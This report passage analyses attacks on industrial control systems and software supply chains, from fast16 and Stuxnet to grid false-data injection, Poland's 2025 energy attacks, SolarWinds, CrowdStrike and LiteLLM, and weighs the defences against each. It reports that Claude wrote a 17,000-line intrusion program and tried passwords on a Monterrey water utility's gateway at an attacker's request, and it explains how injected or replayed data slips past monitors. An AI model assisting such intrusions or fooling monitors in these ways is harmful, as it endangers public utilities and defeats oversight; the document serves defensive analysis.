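- the user has chosen one of a few mathematical models, mostly ones for high explosives;
- certain values in the simulation have grown to five times their starting level;
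- the density of the material has reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

Uranium normally has a density of about 19, which would account for one of Reversemode's unexplained numbers. According to Symantec, uranium reaches 30 only when it is shock-compressed in an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze a core. The remaining mechanism uses a simpler test, cutting the output to a tenth when an input is between 30 and 65.

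In LS-DYNA, the calculated stresses start to fall below their true values at a density of 30, along a line that would reach 1% of the true value at 60. At 33, the program would report about 90% of the true stress. A user who tested an infected copy on a car crash, or on a textbook problem with a known answer, would get correct results.

### What researchers infer about fast16

Nothing in the code identifies its author. The main clue is a US National Security Agency (NSA) file that a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid clashes with other countries' operations. The entry for fast16 told them there was nothing to see and to carry on. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* concludes that the United States, Israel or another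 ally probably wrote it. That is plausible, but the entry proves only that the NSA knew of the driver and did not want its operators to interfere with it.

The evidence that fast16 targeted nuclear weapons research comes from the conditions in its code, and is stronger than the evidence that the research was Iran's, which is indirect. David Albright, the physicist who led the Natanz estimate, told Zero Day that the timing, the access needed and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. None of these analyses identifies a computer that fast16 infected.

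Accounts of its effect conflict. According to Zero Day, the malware made the pressure in the core look too low, so that engineers would think a workable design had failed and waste time trying to fix it. Symantec's own report leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd results. When Symantec ran a simulation with the tampering, the material compressed more than it should have, which on its own would make a design look better than it was.

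Experts might also have noticed something wrong, because the malware altered only some outputs, and the altered values could disagree with others that depend on them. Albright thinks a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably have looked normal, but on the LS-DYNA line the reduction reaches 5% at a density of about 31.5 and then keeps growing. Symantec offers another clue, which it calls anecdotal. The malware contains rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers saw strange results, blamed the latest release and went back to the previous one, and the attackers then added rules for that version.

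SentinelLABS says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, which is true only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The oldest version of Stuxnet was already in development in 2005, so Zero Day is right to treat the two as contemporaries.

### Altering readings without raising an alarm

A monitor can expose false data only by comparing it with accurate data. At Natanz, the alarms compared the pressure with safe limits, but the pressure reading came through the infected controller. SentinelLABS notes that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed fast16. But the malware spread to other computers on the same network, which could have produced the same wrong answer.

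Power grids use a more demanding check, which compares many meters with one another. In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how an attacker can defeat it, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. A grid operator can't directly measure everything that matters, so a program called a state estimator works out the unknown quantities from the available readings. In its simplified linear form, it assumes that

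z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the list of unknown quantities. H is a table of numbers, fixed by the layout of the grid, that gives the effect of each unknown on each meter, and e is the measurement error. There are more meters than unknowns, so sound readings must roughly agree. The estimator chooses the value of x that fits the readings best, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors:

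x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. If it is too large, the program classifies at least one reading as bad.

Suppose an attacker picks any false shift c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate has moved by exactly the amount the attacker chose, but the residual has not changed, so the alarm cannot detect the shift however low the operator sets its threshold.

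In the simplest case, two meters measure the power on the same line, which actually carries 100 megawatts. H is therefore a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the two readings.

| Tampering | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 99 | 100 | +1, −1 |
| Add 10 to both | 111 | 109 | 110 | +1, −1 |
| Add 10 to meter A only | 111 | 99 | 105 | +6, −6 |

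Adding 10 to both meters moves the estimate by 10 without leaving a trace. Adding 10 to one of them makes the readings disagree.

A replay attack achieves the same thing without any algebra. The attacker plays back earlier readings, which still agree with one another and so produce the same residual that passed the test when they were recorded. Stuxnet replayed a 21-second recording of genuine values as if they were current.

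To inject false data, the attacker must be able to change every meter for which Hc is not zero, and must know H, which means knowing how the grid's lines connect and their electrical properties. Because real grids are not exactly linear, an attack calculated with the simplified equation leaves some residual in a more exact model, and the residual grows with the size of the shift. In a large grid, though, each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities, so an attacker who wants to falsify data for one place may need to control only the meters around it.

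### Independent sensors, protected meters and test signals

One remedy is a sensor that does not share a signal path with the others. Langner thinks that anyone in the Natanz centrifuge hall without ear protection would have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again. A microphone with its own wiring and display could have detected the same changes. Such a sensor costs money to install and maintain, and somebody has to monitor it.

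The operator must also decide, before an attack, to give an independent sensor more weight than the others. Suppose a third meter on the power line is independent and correctly reads 100, while an attacker has raised the other two to 111 and 109. The average is now 106.7 and the residuals are +4.3, +2.3 and −6.7. The check detects the disagreement, but the correct meter has the largest residual. A program that discards the worst reading and recalculates would remove the only correct one and report 110.

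Protecting selected meters avoids this difficulty. If the attacker cannot alter meter B, any false shift shows up as a disagreement between A and B. In general, to protect a system with n unknown quantities, the operator must protect at least n meters, chosen so that their readings alone would determine all n quantities. An undetectable attack would then have to leave every protected reading unchanged, and the only shift that does so is zero. A grid with 1,000 unknowns therefore needs at least 1,000 protected meters. The protection must also cover the whole path from the instrument to the monitor. Encrypting the signal from a pressure sensor would not have helped at Natanz, where the malicious code changed the readings after they reached the controller.

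A third approach adds small random changes to the commands and looks for their effect in the readings. The controller in the water district from the start of this report might vary its pump speed at random by up to 1% every few seconds, while a separate monitor logs the variations. The pressure in the pipe should follow the same pattern with a short delay. A recording of the pressure from an hour earlier would contain an earlier pattern, so the monitor can detect that it is old.

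The random variations make control slightly worse and add some wear to the pump, and they must be large enough to stand out from the sensor's ordinary noise. An attacker who can read the commands and predict how the plant responds can still add the expected pattern to the false readings. Stuxnet's code could read the commands because it sat between the controller's program and the valves. The variations also expose a recording but not a constant error. If an attacker adds 1 bar to the live pressure reading, the reading still rises and falls with the pump as it should.

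All of these measures would have needed some adaptation to work against fast16, because a simulation has no sensors. The nearest equivalent to a test signal is a problem with a known answer, but fast16 did not alter the results of ordinary problems. Users would have had to run their actual work, with the same explosives and densities, on a clean computer on a separate network.

### Checking the output of a trained model

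LS-DYNA solves equations that its users know. If a clean copy and a suspect copy give different stresses for the same problem, one of them is wrong, and the engineers can use the equations to find out which. They can't check a trained controller this way, because no formula gives the correct speed for a pump at seven in the morning with rain forecast. Many answers are acceptable, and two training runs on the same records may produce different ones.

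Suppose two models trained without tampering usually differ by about 3 percentage points of pump speed. A saboteur who raises one model's output by 2 points stays within that range. Over thousands of readings, an engineer could find that one model runs the pump faster on average. That would not show the model was wrong, because it might have learned something useful about morning demand.

For a stricter comparison, the utility can keep an approved copy of the same model on a separate computer and give it the same inputs. The two should produce the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any larger gap means that someone has changed the weights or the code on one of the machines. This would catch tampering in memory of the kind fast16 used, even if the files on the disk looked sound. The comparison requires a complete record of the inputs and, like a check of the weight file, a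 sound approved copy. It cannot detect false sensor readings, because both copies receive them.

The remaining option is to check the model against the plant itself. Engineers may not know the right pump speed, but they know that the pressure should stay between, say, 3.5 and 5 bar, and an independent gauge can check that. These limits prevent burst mains more reliably than slow damage. A model could keep the pressure 0.3 bar too high every night without crossing them, and if more pipes failed over the next few years, the utility could reasonably blame their age.

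## Poland, December 2025: corrupted firmware at wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto remote terminal units (RTUs) at wind and solar farms in Poland. Without working firmware, the stored software that runs a device, the units restarted endlessly and were unusable. At least 30 farms lost contact with the companies that supervise them. On the same day, during frost and snowstorms, the attackers also struck a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* of January 2026. The attackers did their damage openly, unlike Stuxnet and fast16, whose damage was hidden behind normal-looking results. They needed little knowledge of how a wind farm works.

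### From the firewall to the controllers

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually with no staff on site. The substation's remote terminal unit (RTU) sends data to the distribution operator, the company that runs the regional grid, and relays the operator's commands. At every farm the attackers hit, a FortiGate device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote logins. The gateway could be reached from the internet and accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

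The attackers reset every FortiGate to its factory settings and destroyed much of the evidence, so CERT Polska could not establish how they first got in. In the past, some of the devices had flaws that let outsiders run code on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to many farms.

Many farms had divided their networks into separate segments, the measure that performed best in the Michigan researchers' simulated grid. Segmentation gave little protection here because the attackers had administrator rights on the FortiGate that enforced it. They probably used those rights to find an account that could reach every segment, and could have created one if none had existed.

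Behind the firewall, the attackers found default passwords on one type of device after another.

| Device | How the attackers got in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs, at most of the farms | Default account | Loaded corrupted firmware |
| Mikronika RTUs | Default password for an account with full control | Deleted all the files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default file-transfer account | Deleted files the relays need to run |
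| Operators' computers on site | Default administrator password set at installation | Ran DynoWiper, a program that destroys files |
| Moxa converters, which link serial equipment to the network | Default login | Reset them, then set a new password and an unreachable address |

Some of the operators' computers had a different administrator password, which the attackers tried and failed to break, and those machines survived. The relays, which detect and isolate faults, would also have been safer if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, which would have disabled the default account.

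The attackers automated at least part of the work. Their tools attacked devices in order of network address and stopped working through a segment when one attack failed. A single changed password may therefore have protected the devices with later addresses in that segment, though operators could not have relied on this.

### Firmware that could not start

The default account on the Hitachi RTUs had permission to replace firmware. The attackers used it to upload a file with meaningless bytes at the point where the processor starts executing code. The processor reached an instruction it could not execute, the unit restarted, and the cycle repeated. The file was labelled version 13.5.3.0, which none of the affected farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original firmware elsewhere.

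Hitachi Energy had already added a defence against this in firmware version 13.2.1, which could check an update's digital signature to see whether the file had changed since the manufacturer approved it. However, owners had to switch the check on, and none of the units that supported it had it on. CERT Polska lists four firmware versions in use at the farms. Three were older than 13.2.1, so the owners of those units would have had to update the firmware before they could use the check.

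Turning on signature checking might not have blocked the corrupted firmware, because a flaw catalogued as CVE-2024-2617 let a logged-in user with sufficient rights bypass the check. The only version at the farms that supported signature checking, 13.5.2, falls within the affected range in CISA's January 2025 advisory, *Hitachi Energy RTU500 Series Product*. CERT Polska says version 13.7.7 fixed the flaw.

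Official sources differ on the remedy. CISA's advisory recommends version 13.6.1, with the check switched on in every communication unit of the RTU, since one RTU can contain several. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw in April 2024, twenty months before the attack. Its entry, *CVE-2024-2617* (2024), adds a condition: the bypass works if the owner has not switched the check on in every communication unit. If that is right, an owner who had done so would have been protected even on the older firmware, and CERT Polska's warning applies only to owners who had switched the check on in some units but not all. The cautious course is to install 13.7.7 or later and switch the check on in every unit.

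According to The Hacker News, Hitachi Energy pointed to vulnerable firewalls, outdated firmware, default passwords and disabled security features. CERT Polska's findings support all of this, but Hitachi Energy blamed only the owners, even though it had made signature checking optional. A unit would accept unsigned firmware until somebody changed a setting.

A trained controller can have the same weakness, because its weights also arrive in a file. A pump controller that accepts any file from a logged-in user would accept random weights, just as the RTUs accepted broken firmware. Operators would notice broken firmware because the device stops working, but they would not notice an altered model that still ran the pump. Checking the model's version number would not help, since an attacker can set it to anything.

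### What Poland lost and what it kept

The distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because an RTU relays readings and commands, and generation does not depend on it. Poland's transmission operator found no effect on the stability of the national grid. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but it cites analyses showing that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid at that time.

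At the large heat plant, the attackers had stolen the database of user accounts. They distributed DynoWiper through the plant's own system for managing computers. Antivirus software did not recognise the program, but a second security product had placed decoy files on the machines and raised an alarm when something began to change them. This second product stopped the overwriting on more than 100 computers. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day and failed again, and the plant's customers kept their heating.

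Politicians have described the danger very differently. In the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, ministers claim that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system was never at risk, according to *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* by Dragos, which helped respond to the attack. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heat customers, and the British figure may mistakenly apply that number to electricity. Losing heat in a cold spell would still have been serious.

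### A second heat plant, reached by mobile network

CERT Polska disclosed another victim in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. A steam turbine and the process-water treatment system had shut down that same morning at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's managers assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, much as staff at Maroochy had first blamed the installation. The managers reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened.

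The attackers had started from a wind farm. Its substation had a mobile router linking it to the distribution operator through a private APN, a mobile data network closed to the public. As a precaution, the operator required all its communication with the RTU to use a serial protocol, and the farm complied. Nobody had set any rules for the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach through the firewall they already controlled. The installer had changed the router's default password, but the attackers logged in with the new one. CERT Polska could not determine how they got it.

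From 18 December the attackers searched the private network and found a controller at the heat plant that still used its factory password. Any device on the network could contact any other, so the attackers could get from the farm to the plant even though the two sites had no business connection. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that entered an industrial network this way. It found the same open configuration at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad.

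The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On the morning of 29 December they put the Siemens controllers into stop mode and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. Every destructive step used a function the equipment supports, so the attackers needed no malware (The Hacker News, 2026). Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power.

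Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs. The attackers had also damaged the controller they came in through so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Investigators were lucky that the mobile router ran older software, which kept its event log through a factory reset. Without that log and the mobile company's records, the contractor might still be blamed.

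CERT Polska now advises operators to block contact between devices on a private APN. Operators who cannot verify how someone else has configured the network should trust it no more than the internet. If a utility sends model updates to its pumping stations over such a network, the private connection does not prove that an update came from the utility.

### Which Russian group did it

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but have named two different groups. CERT Polska found that traffic between the hacked servers and routers the attackers used largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Western governments link that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service.

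Two security firms, ESET and Dragos, pointed instead to Sandworm, a group associated with Russian military intelligence (the GRU). Both had moderate confidence in this attribution. Dragos calls the group it suspects ELECTRUM and says it overlaps with Sandworm. ESET relied partly on similarities between DynoWiper and an earlier program that it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. CERT Polska also saw resemblances to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to identify anyone. ESET added that it knew of no other group that had used such programs against targets in the European Union. This argument is weak because any group's first attack of this kind would lack a precedent.

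ESET suggested that a different group working with Sandworm might have prepared the attack. That would reconcile some of the evidence, but CERT Polska also found the Static Tundra infrastructure in the destructive stage, when the attackers distributed DynoWiper at the large heat plant and damaged its server disks. If two groups took part, they probably shared infrastructure as well as passwords.

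In July 2026 the UK and EU member states formally blamed Centre 16. Governments can draw on secret intelligence, so their agreement is some evidence, though outsiders can't check that intelligence. CERT Polska has the stronger case on the public evidence. Its follow-up doesn't attribute the attack on the second heat plant to anyone, as The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes, but a separate attacker is unlikely because the attack came through one of the compromised wind farms.

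### Ukraine in 2015 and American waterworks in 2026

In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine also overwrote firmware, in devices that connected substations to their control centres, but they first took over the control systems of regional grid companies and opened circuit breakers. This affected about 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The ruined firmware then made it harder to restore power, because operators could not close the breakers remotely and had to send crews. In Poland, the attackers destroyed the remote link without first using it to give a harmful command. Nobody has established whether they lacked the skill or the time, or did not want a blackout.

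In July 2026, a cruder attack on American water utilities had more physical effect than the Polish one. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency dated 30 July, says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers reached PLCs directly over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, as the Polish attackers had done to the Moxa converters. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* reports that some systems told customers to boil their water.

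The American case differed from Poland's mostly in what the devices did. A Polish RTU carried messages, so a farm could run without it. Some of the American PLCs only monitored equipment, while others controlled it. The FBI and EPA found that the consequences depended on this difference and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Likewise, disabling a trained model that controls a pump can stop the water unless something simpler takes over.

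At least one utility noticed differences between sites that should have matched, then found that someone had changed its PLC programs. Mondaq describes related attacks in which intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions without alerting operators, which is more dangerous than a lockout because the plant still appears to be protected. The FBI and EPA do not name a culprit. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that US officials suspected Iran but had not ruled out an attacker posing as someone else.

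The agencies also advise using the key switch found on many PLCs, which blocks changes to the program, settings and firmware when it is in the "run" position. On equipment that has one, this would have hindered the Polish attackers too. Staff must inspect the program before turning the key, because the switch also protects a program that an attacker has already altered. The switch suits a trained controller that receives a new model twice a year but is impractical for one that retrains every night. The agencies also list private APNs as a way to isolate equipment, but they published that advice nine days before CERT Polska explained how attackers had crossed one.

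### Does ignorance of the process hold attackers back?

Attackers now often reach industrial equipment but seldom wreck it. Help Net Security argues that most of them do not understand the machinery well enough, and quotes Kaspersky's description of many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". If so, AI could remove an important safeguard by giving attackers that knowledge.

The attack on the Israeli food producer is the best evidence for the argument. The intruder switched valves in the refrigeration system to manual control and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. The commands were easy to send, but the intruder needed either an understanding of refrigeration or luck to choose them. Forcing open every valve within reach might have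 destroyed the same compressors, so the damage alone does not show which the intruder had.

ZionSiphon, the failed malware aimed at Israeli water plants, supports the argument less well than Help Net Security suggests. Its developers chose sensible targets: the security firm Darktrace found that they intended to raise chlorine levels and push flow and pressure to the maximum. But the code that checks whether the malware has reached the right kind of plant contains a logical error, so the malware deletes itself instead of attacking. Much of the code for communicating with industrial devices was also unfinished. A programmer who knew water treatment thoroughly could still make these mistakes, and an AI coding assistant can help fix mistakes of this kind.

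The second Polish heat plant and the American waterworks show how much attackers can do without process knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about steam can still halt a turbine by putting its controller into stop mode. The heat plant recovered quickly, however, because nothing had broken. Process knowledge seems to matter less for interrupting a service than for causing damage that takes weeks to repair. According to Dragos, attackers could also increase the harm by gaining the same access at many more sites at once. That would take labour or automation, but little engineering.

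Attackers also need to know the particular site. At the Polish heat plant, the attackers failed to reach one set of motor drives, most likely because they tried the wrong network port. Elsewhere in the campaign, they took screenshots of control systems and stole emails and files about industrial networks. A language model trained on public text may be able to explain how turbines work in general, but attackers still have to find out which controller runs the turbine at a particular plant. A model could speed that up by searching thousands of stolen documents, which may help attackers more than its general explanations.

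The main reason to think AI already supplies the missing knowledge is the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, which Dragos analysed. The attacker had been looking for data to steal. Claude wrote the 17,000-line program used in the intrusion and identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. When the attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, it tried likely passwords across accounts, but none worked.

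The case supports the claim that a model can point a data thief towards a water supply he had not thought of attacking. That could increase the number of attempts, even if most still fail. Help Net Security's conclusion that the model provided exactly what such attackers lack overstates what happened. Recognising an industrial gateway takes knowledge of computer networks, which is very different from knowing which valve will destroy a compressor. The attempt ended too early to show whether Claude knew anything of that sort.

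CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of the program that the attackers used to destroy files at the manufacturer. That part overwrote only pieces of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran significantly slower than overwriting the whole file would have. Newer models would probably do better, so this is weak evidence about the next attack. Booz Allen's trial on a test plant is better evidence of what models can do, although the models in that trial also relied heavily on default passwords.

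If a trained controller predicts how pressure responds to pump speed, someone with a stolen copy can test commands on it without touching the plant. But its predictions are reliable only for conditions like those in its training data, which come mostly from normal operation. A model trained only on data from healthy refrigeration, for example, can't reliably predict what happens when a compressor fills with liquid.

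## SolarWinds and CrowdStrike: how far one trusted update reaches

The attackers in Poland had to break into each wind and solar farm and corrupt the devices there. An attacker who gets a change into a supplier's update doesn't have to break into each site, because the supplier's customers install the update. Russian spies did this in 2020 through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software monitors computer networks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The SolarWinds attackers made little use of the access they gained, so the CrowdStrike accident better shows how much one bad update can disrupt.

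### How attackers changed SolarWinds' product

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A build server then compiles it, turning it into the program that customers install. The attackers left SolarWinds' stored source code alone and put a program called Sunspot on the build server for Orion, the company's network monitoring product. CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, describes in CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* how the program worked:

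1. Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server had started to build Orion.
2. It compared one source file with a stored fingerprint, probably to make sure that the attackers' replacement would fit.
3. It swapped in the replacement, which contained a backdoor known as Sunburst, before the compiler read the file.
4. When the build ended, it put the original file back.

The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might have caused, since a failed or unusual build would have led the developers to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the finished program and published it as an ordinary update. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the attackers had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it. A developer who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

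According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested their method of inserting code. SolarWinds released the infected versions of Orion between March and June 2020, and the attack became public that December. SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in.

The company now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed. The comparison works because developers can make the same source code produce the same program every time. This is much harder for a trained model, because the developer would have to control every source of randomness in training, including some in the hardware. A supplier of pump controllers could still use the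 method for the steps after training, such as converting the approved weights into the format the controller needs.

### From 18,000 customers to fewer than 100

CISA and other US agencies estimated in a joint statement that about 18,000 Orion customers were affected (CISA, 2021). They said the attackers had broken into the systems of a "much smaller number", including fewer than ten US government agencies identified by then. CISA and its partners judged that the attackers were gathering intelligence. SecurityWeek reports that the United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

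SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers it says downloaded an infected version. According to the company, some never installed that version, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. The company based its estimate on a sample of records showing which servers looked up the attackers' internet address. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but the agencies' statement also suggests it was low.

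Spies have good reason to use a backdoor sparingly, because each further break-in makes discovery more likely, but a saboteur might want to hit every customer at once. Servers without internet access were safe from spying because the backdoor there could not receive instructions. A logic bomb needs no instructions, so it would go off on those servers too, and even inside an isolated control network if staff had carried the update in on a USB stick. The reach of sabotage therefore depends on how many customers installed the update. Nobody has published that number, but it could be far closer to 18,000 than to 100.

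### XZ Utils: a contributor who earned trust

An attacker can also insert code by joining the project that maintains the software. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools used in most versions of Linux, and a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, published a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some computers through their remote login service. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and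 traced the delay to the backdoor. It had reached only preview and frequently updated versions of Linux, because the stable versions that most servers run adopt new software much later.

Jia Tan was an insider, because Collin had granted the access legitimately. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. None of the warning signs in the study of 49 insider cases would have helped, because Jia Tan had no visible grievance and did good work for about two years.

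### A content file that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new versions of the sensor's code extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent "rapid response content", small files that describe new suspicious behaviour to look for, to all customers at once after an automatic check.

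The faster route had a sensible purpose, since a description of a new attack is most useful before the attack spreads. CrowdStrike also correctly regarded the files as configuration data, but the sensor acted on that data inside the kernel, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code.

The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The test rules and the first four rules released, in March and April, accepted anything in field 21, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, the company released a rule that required a real comparison in that field. The automatic check was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it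 let the file through. The sensors then tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The flaw had therefore been on customers' machines for almost five months before anything set it off. A deliberate backdoor can stay hidden in the same way, but its author can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Model weights are also data, as are the limits and setpoints around a model. A supplier that stages changes to its code but sends new weights straight to every site would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. CrowdStrike's own machine-learning models, however, shipped with its sensor code and went through all the same stages.

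### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired in ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost computers they relied on. The disruption was this wide, despite the small share of machines affected, because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run essential services.

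Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. The sensor's driver loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine usually crashed again before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and computers with encrypted disks often also needed a recovery key. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

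Repairs could take longer at a utility whose controllers sit in unstaffed pumping stations. If 50 technicians each visited eight stations a day, they would need 25 days to reach 10,000 stations. Most of those visits would be unnecessary if the controllers kept the previous version and returned to it automatically after a failed start. However, they would not return to it if the new model started normally and then ran the pump badly.

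CrowdStrike made several changes within weeks. The sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, and the company's build tools check that the number of fields matches. Tests now use a real comparison in every field. New content files go to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each, and customers can decide when and where to install them. The new checks and tests prevent this error and others like it, while the staged release also limits the damage from errors nobody has thought of.

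The accident shows how many machines one file can reach, but a deliberate attack could have been worse. CrowdStrike knew at once which file to withdraw, and the affected computers still held their data. Someone who controlled the same update channel could have tried to erase the disks. However, the accident is no evidence that an outsider could have got a malicious file into CrowdStrike's release process.

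### What a staged rollout would catch

Suppose a water company with 10,000 pump controllers sends each new model to 1% of them first, to 10% after a week, and to all of them after another week. The engineers stop the rollout if something goes wrong.

| Fault in the new model or its code | What engineers see during the rollout | Controllers that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The pump stops at once | 100 stopped pumps | 100 |
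| Each controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day | Probably a failure by the end of the second week | 100 or 1,000 |
| The pump fails only in hard frost, and the rollout is in June | Nothing | 10,000 |
| A logic bomb is set for a month after the last stage | Nothing | 10,000 |

For the fault in the second row, 100 controllers run for seven days each in the first week, so there are 700 chances of a failure. The probability of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. In the second week there are 7,000 chances, and the probability rises to 99.9%.

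Seeing a failure helps only if the engineers connect it with the update. If pumps already fail for ordinary reasons at the same rate as the update makes them fail, the engineers would expect seven failures among 1,000 controllers in a week and see about 14, which should make them suspicious. Among the first 100 controllers, they would expect 0.7 and see 1.4, a difference too small to notice.

Staging protects well against faults that appear soon and often, which include most accidents and crude sabotage. It would have stopped CrowdStrike's file at the first group. It does little against a saboteur who knows the schedule and sets the trigger for later. A longer schedule will catch the sabotage only if the trigger fires before the rollout ends, but it also gives people more time to find the problem in some other way, as Freund did with XZ Utils.

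The company can look for some delayed triggers before the rollout. Setting a test controller's clock forward would set off a simple date bomb in the code. Weights can respond only to the model's inputs, so a model that receives pressure readings, the time of day and a weather forecast cannot recognise a calendar date. It could still respond to the first forecast of severe frost, which comes at roughly the same time every year and reaches many towns at once. Engineers could test the model on forecasts from every season, but they cannot try every combination of inputs.

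Whoever controls the rollout can also skip its stages. Most companies need a way to skip them, because a three-week rollout of an urgent security fix leaves 9,000 controllers exposed for the first two weeks. The permission to skip therefore needs at least as much protection as the update itself. Skipping stages should require approval from a second person, on a second device, and the company should still try the update on a few controllers for about an hour, which would have been long enough to expose CrowdStrike's fault.

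### LiteLLM, March 2026: malicious code in an AI package

Attacks through updates have also reached the software that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application use models from many AI companies through one interface. Developers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the computers that installed them.

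The attackers appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that they ran as part of their release process. The source code in LiteLLM's public repository was not affected.

LiteLLM's maintainers write that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's timing is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and gives the time of each step. The maintainers themselves also warn that anyone who installed the package without choosing a version may be affected if they did so as late as 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload. Probably fewer than 119,000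 computers were infected, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

PyPI calculates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Developers who had "pinned" the package, or specified an exact version, did not receive the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, was unaffected for the same reason.

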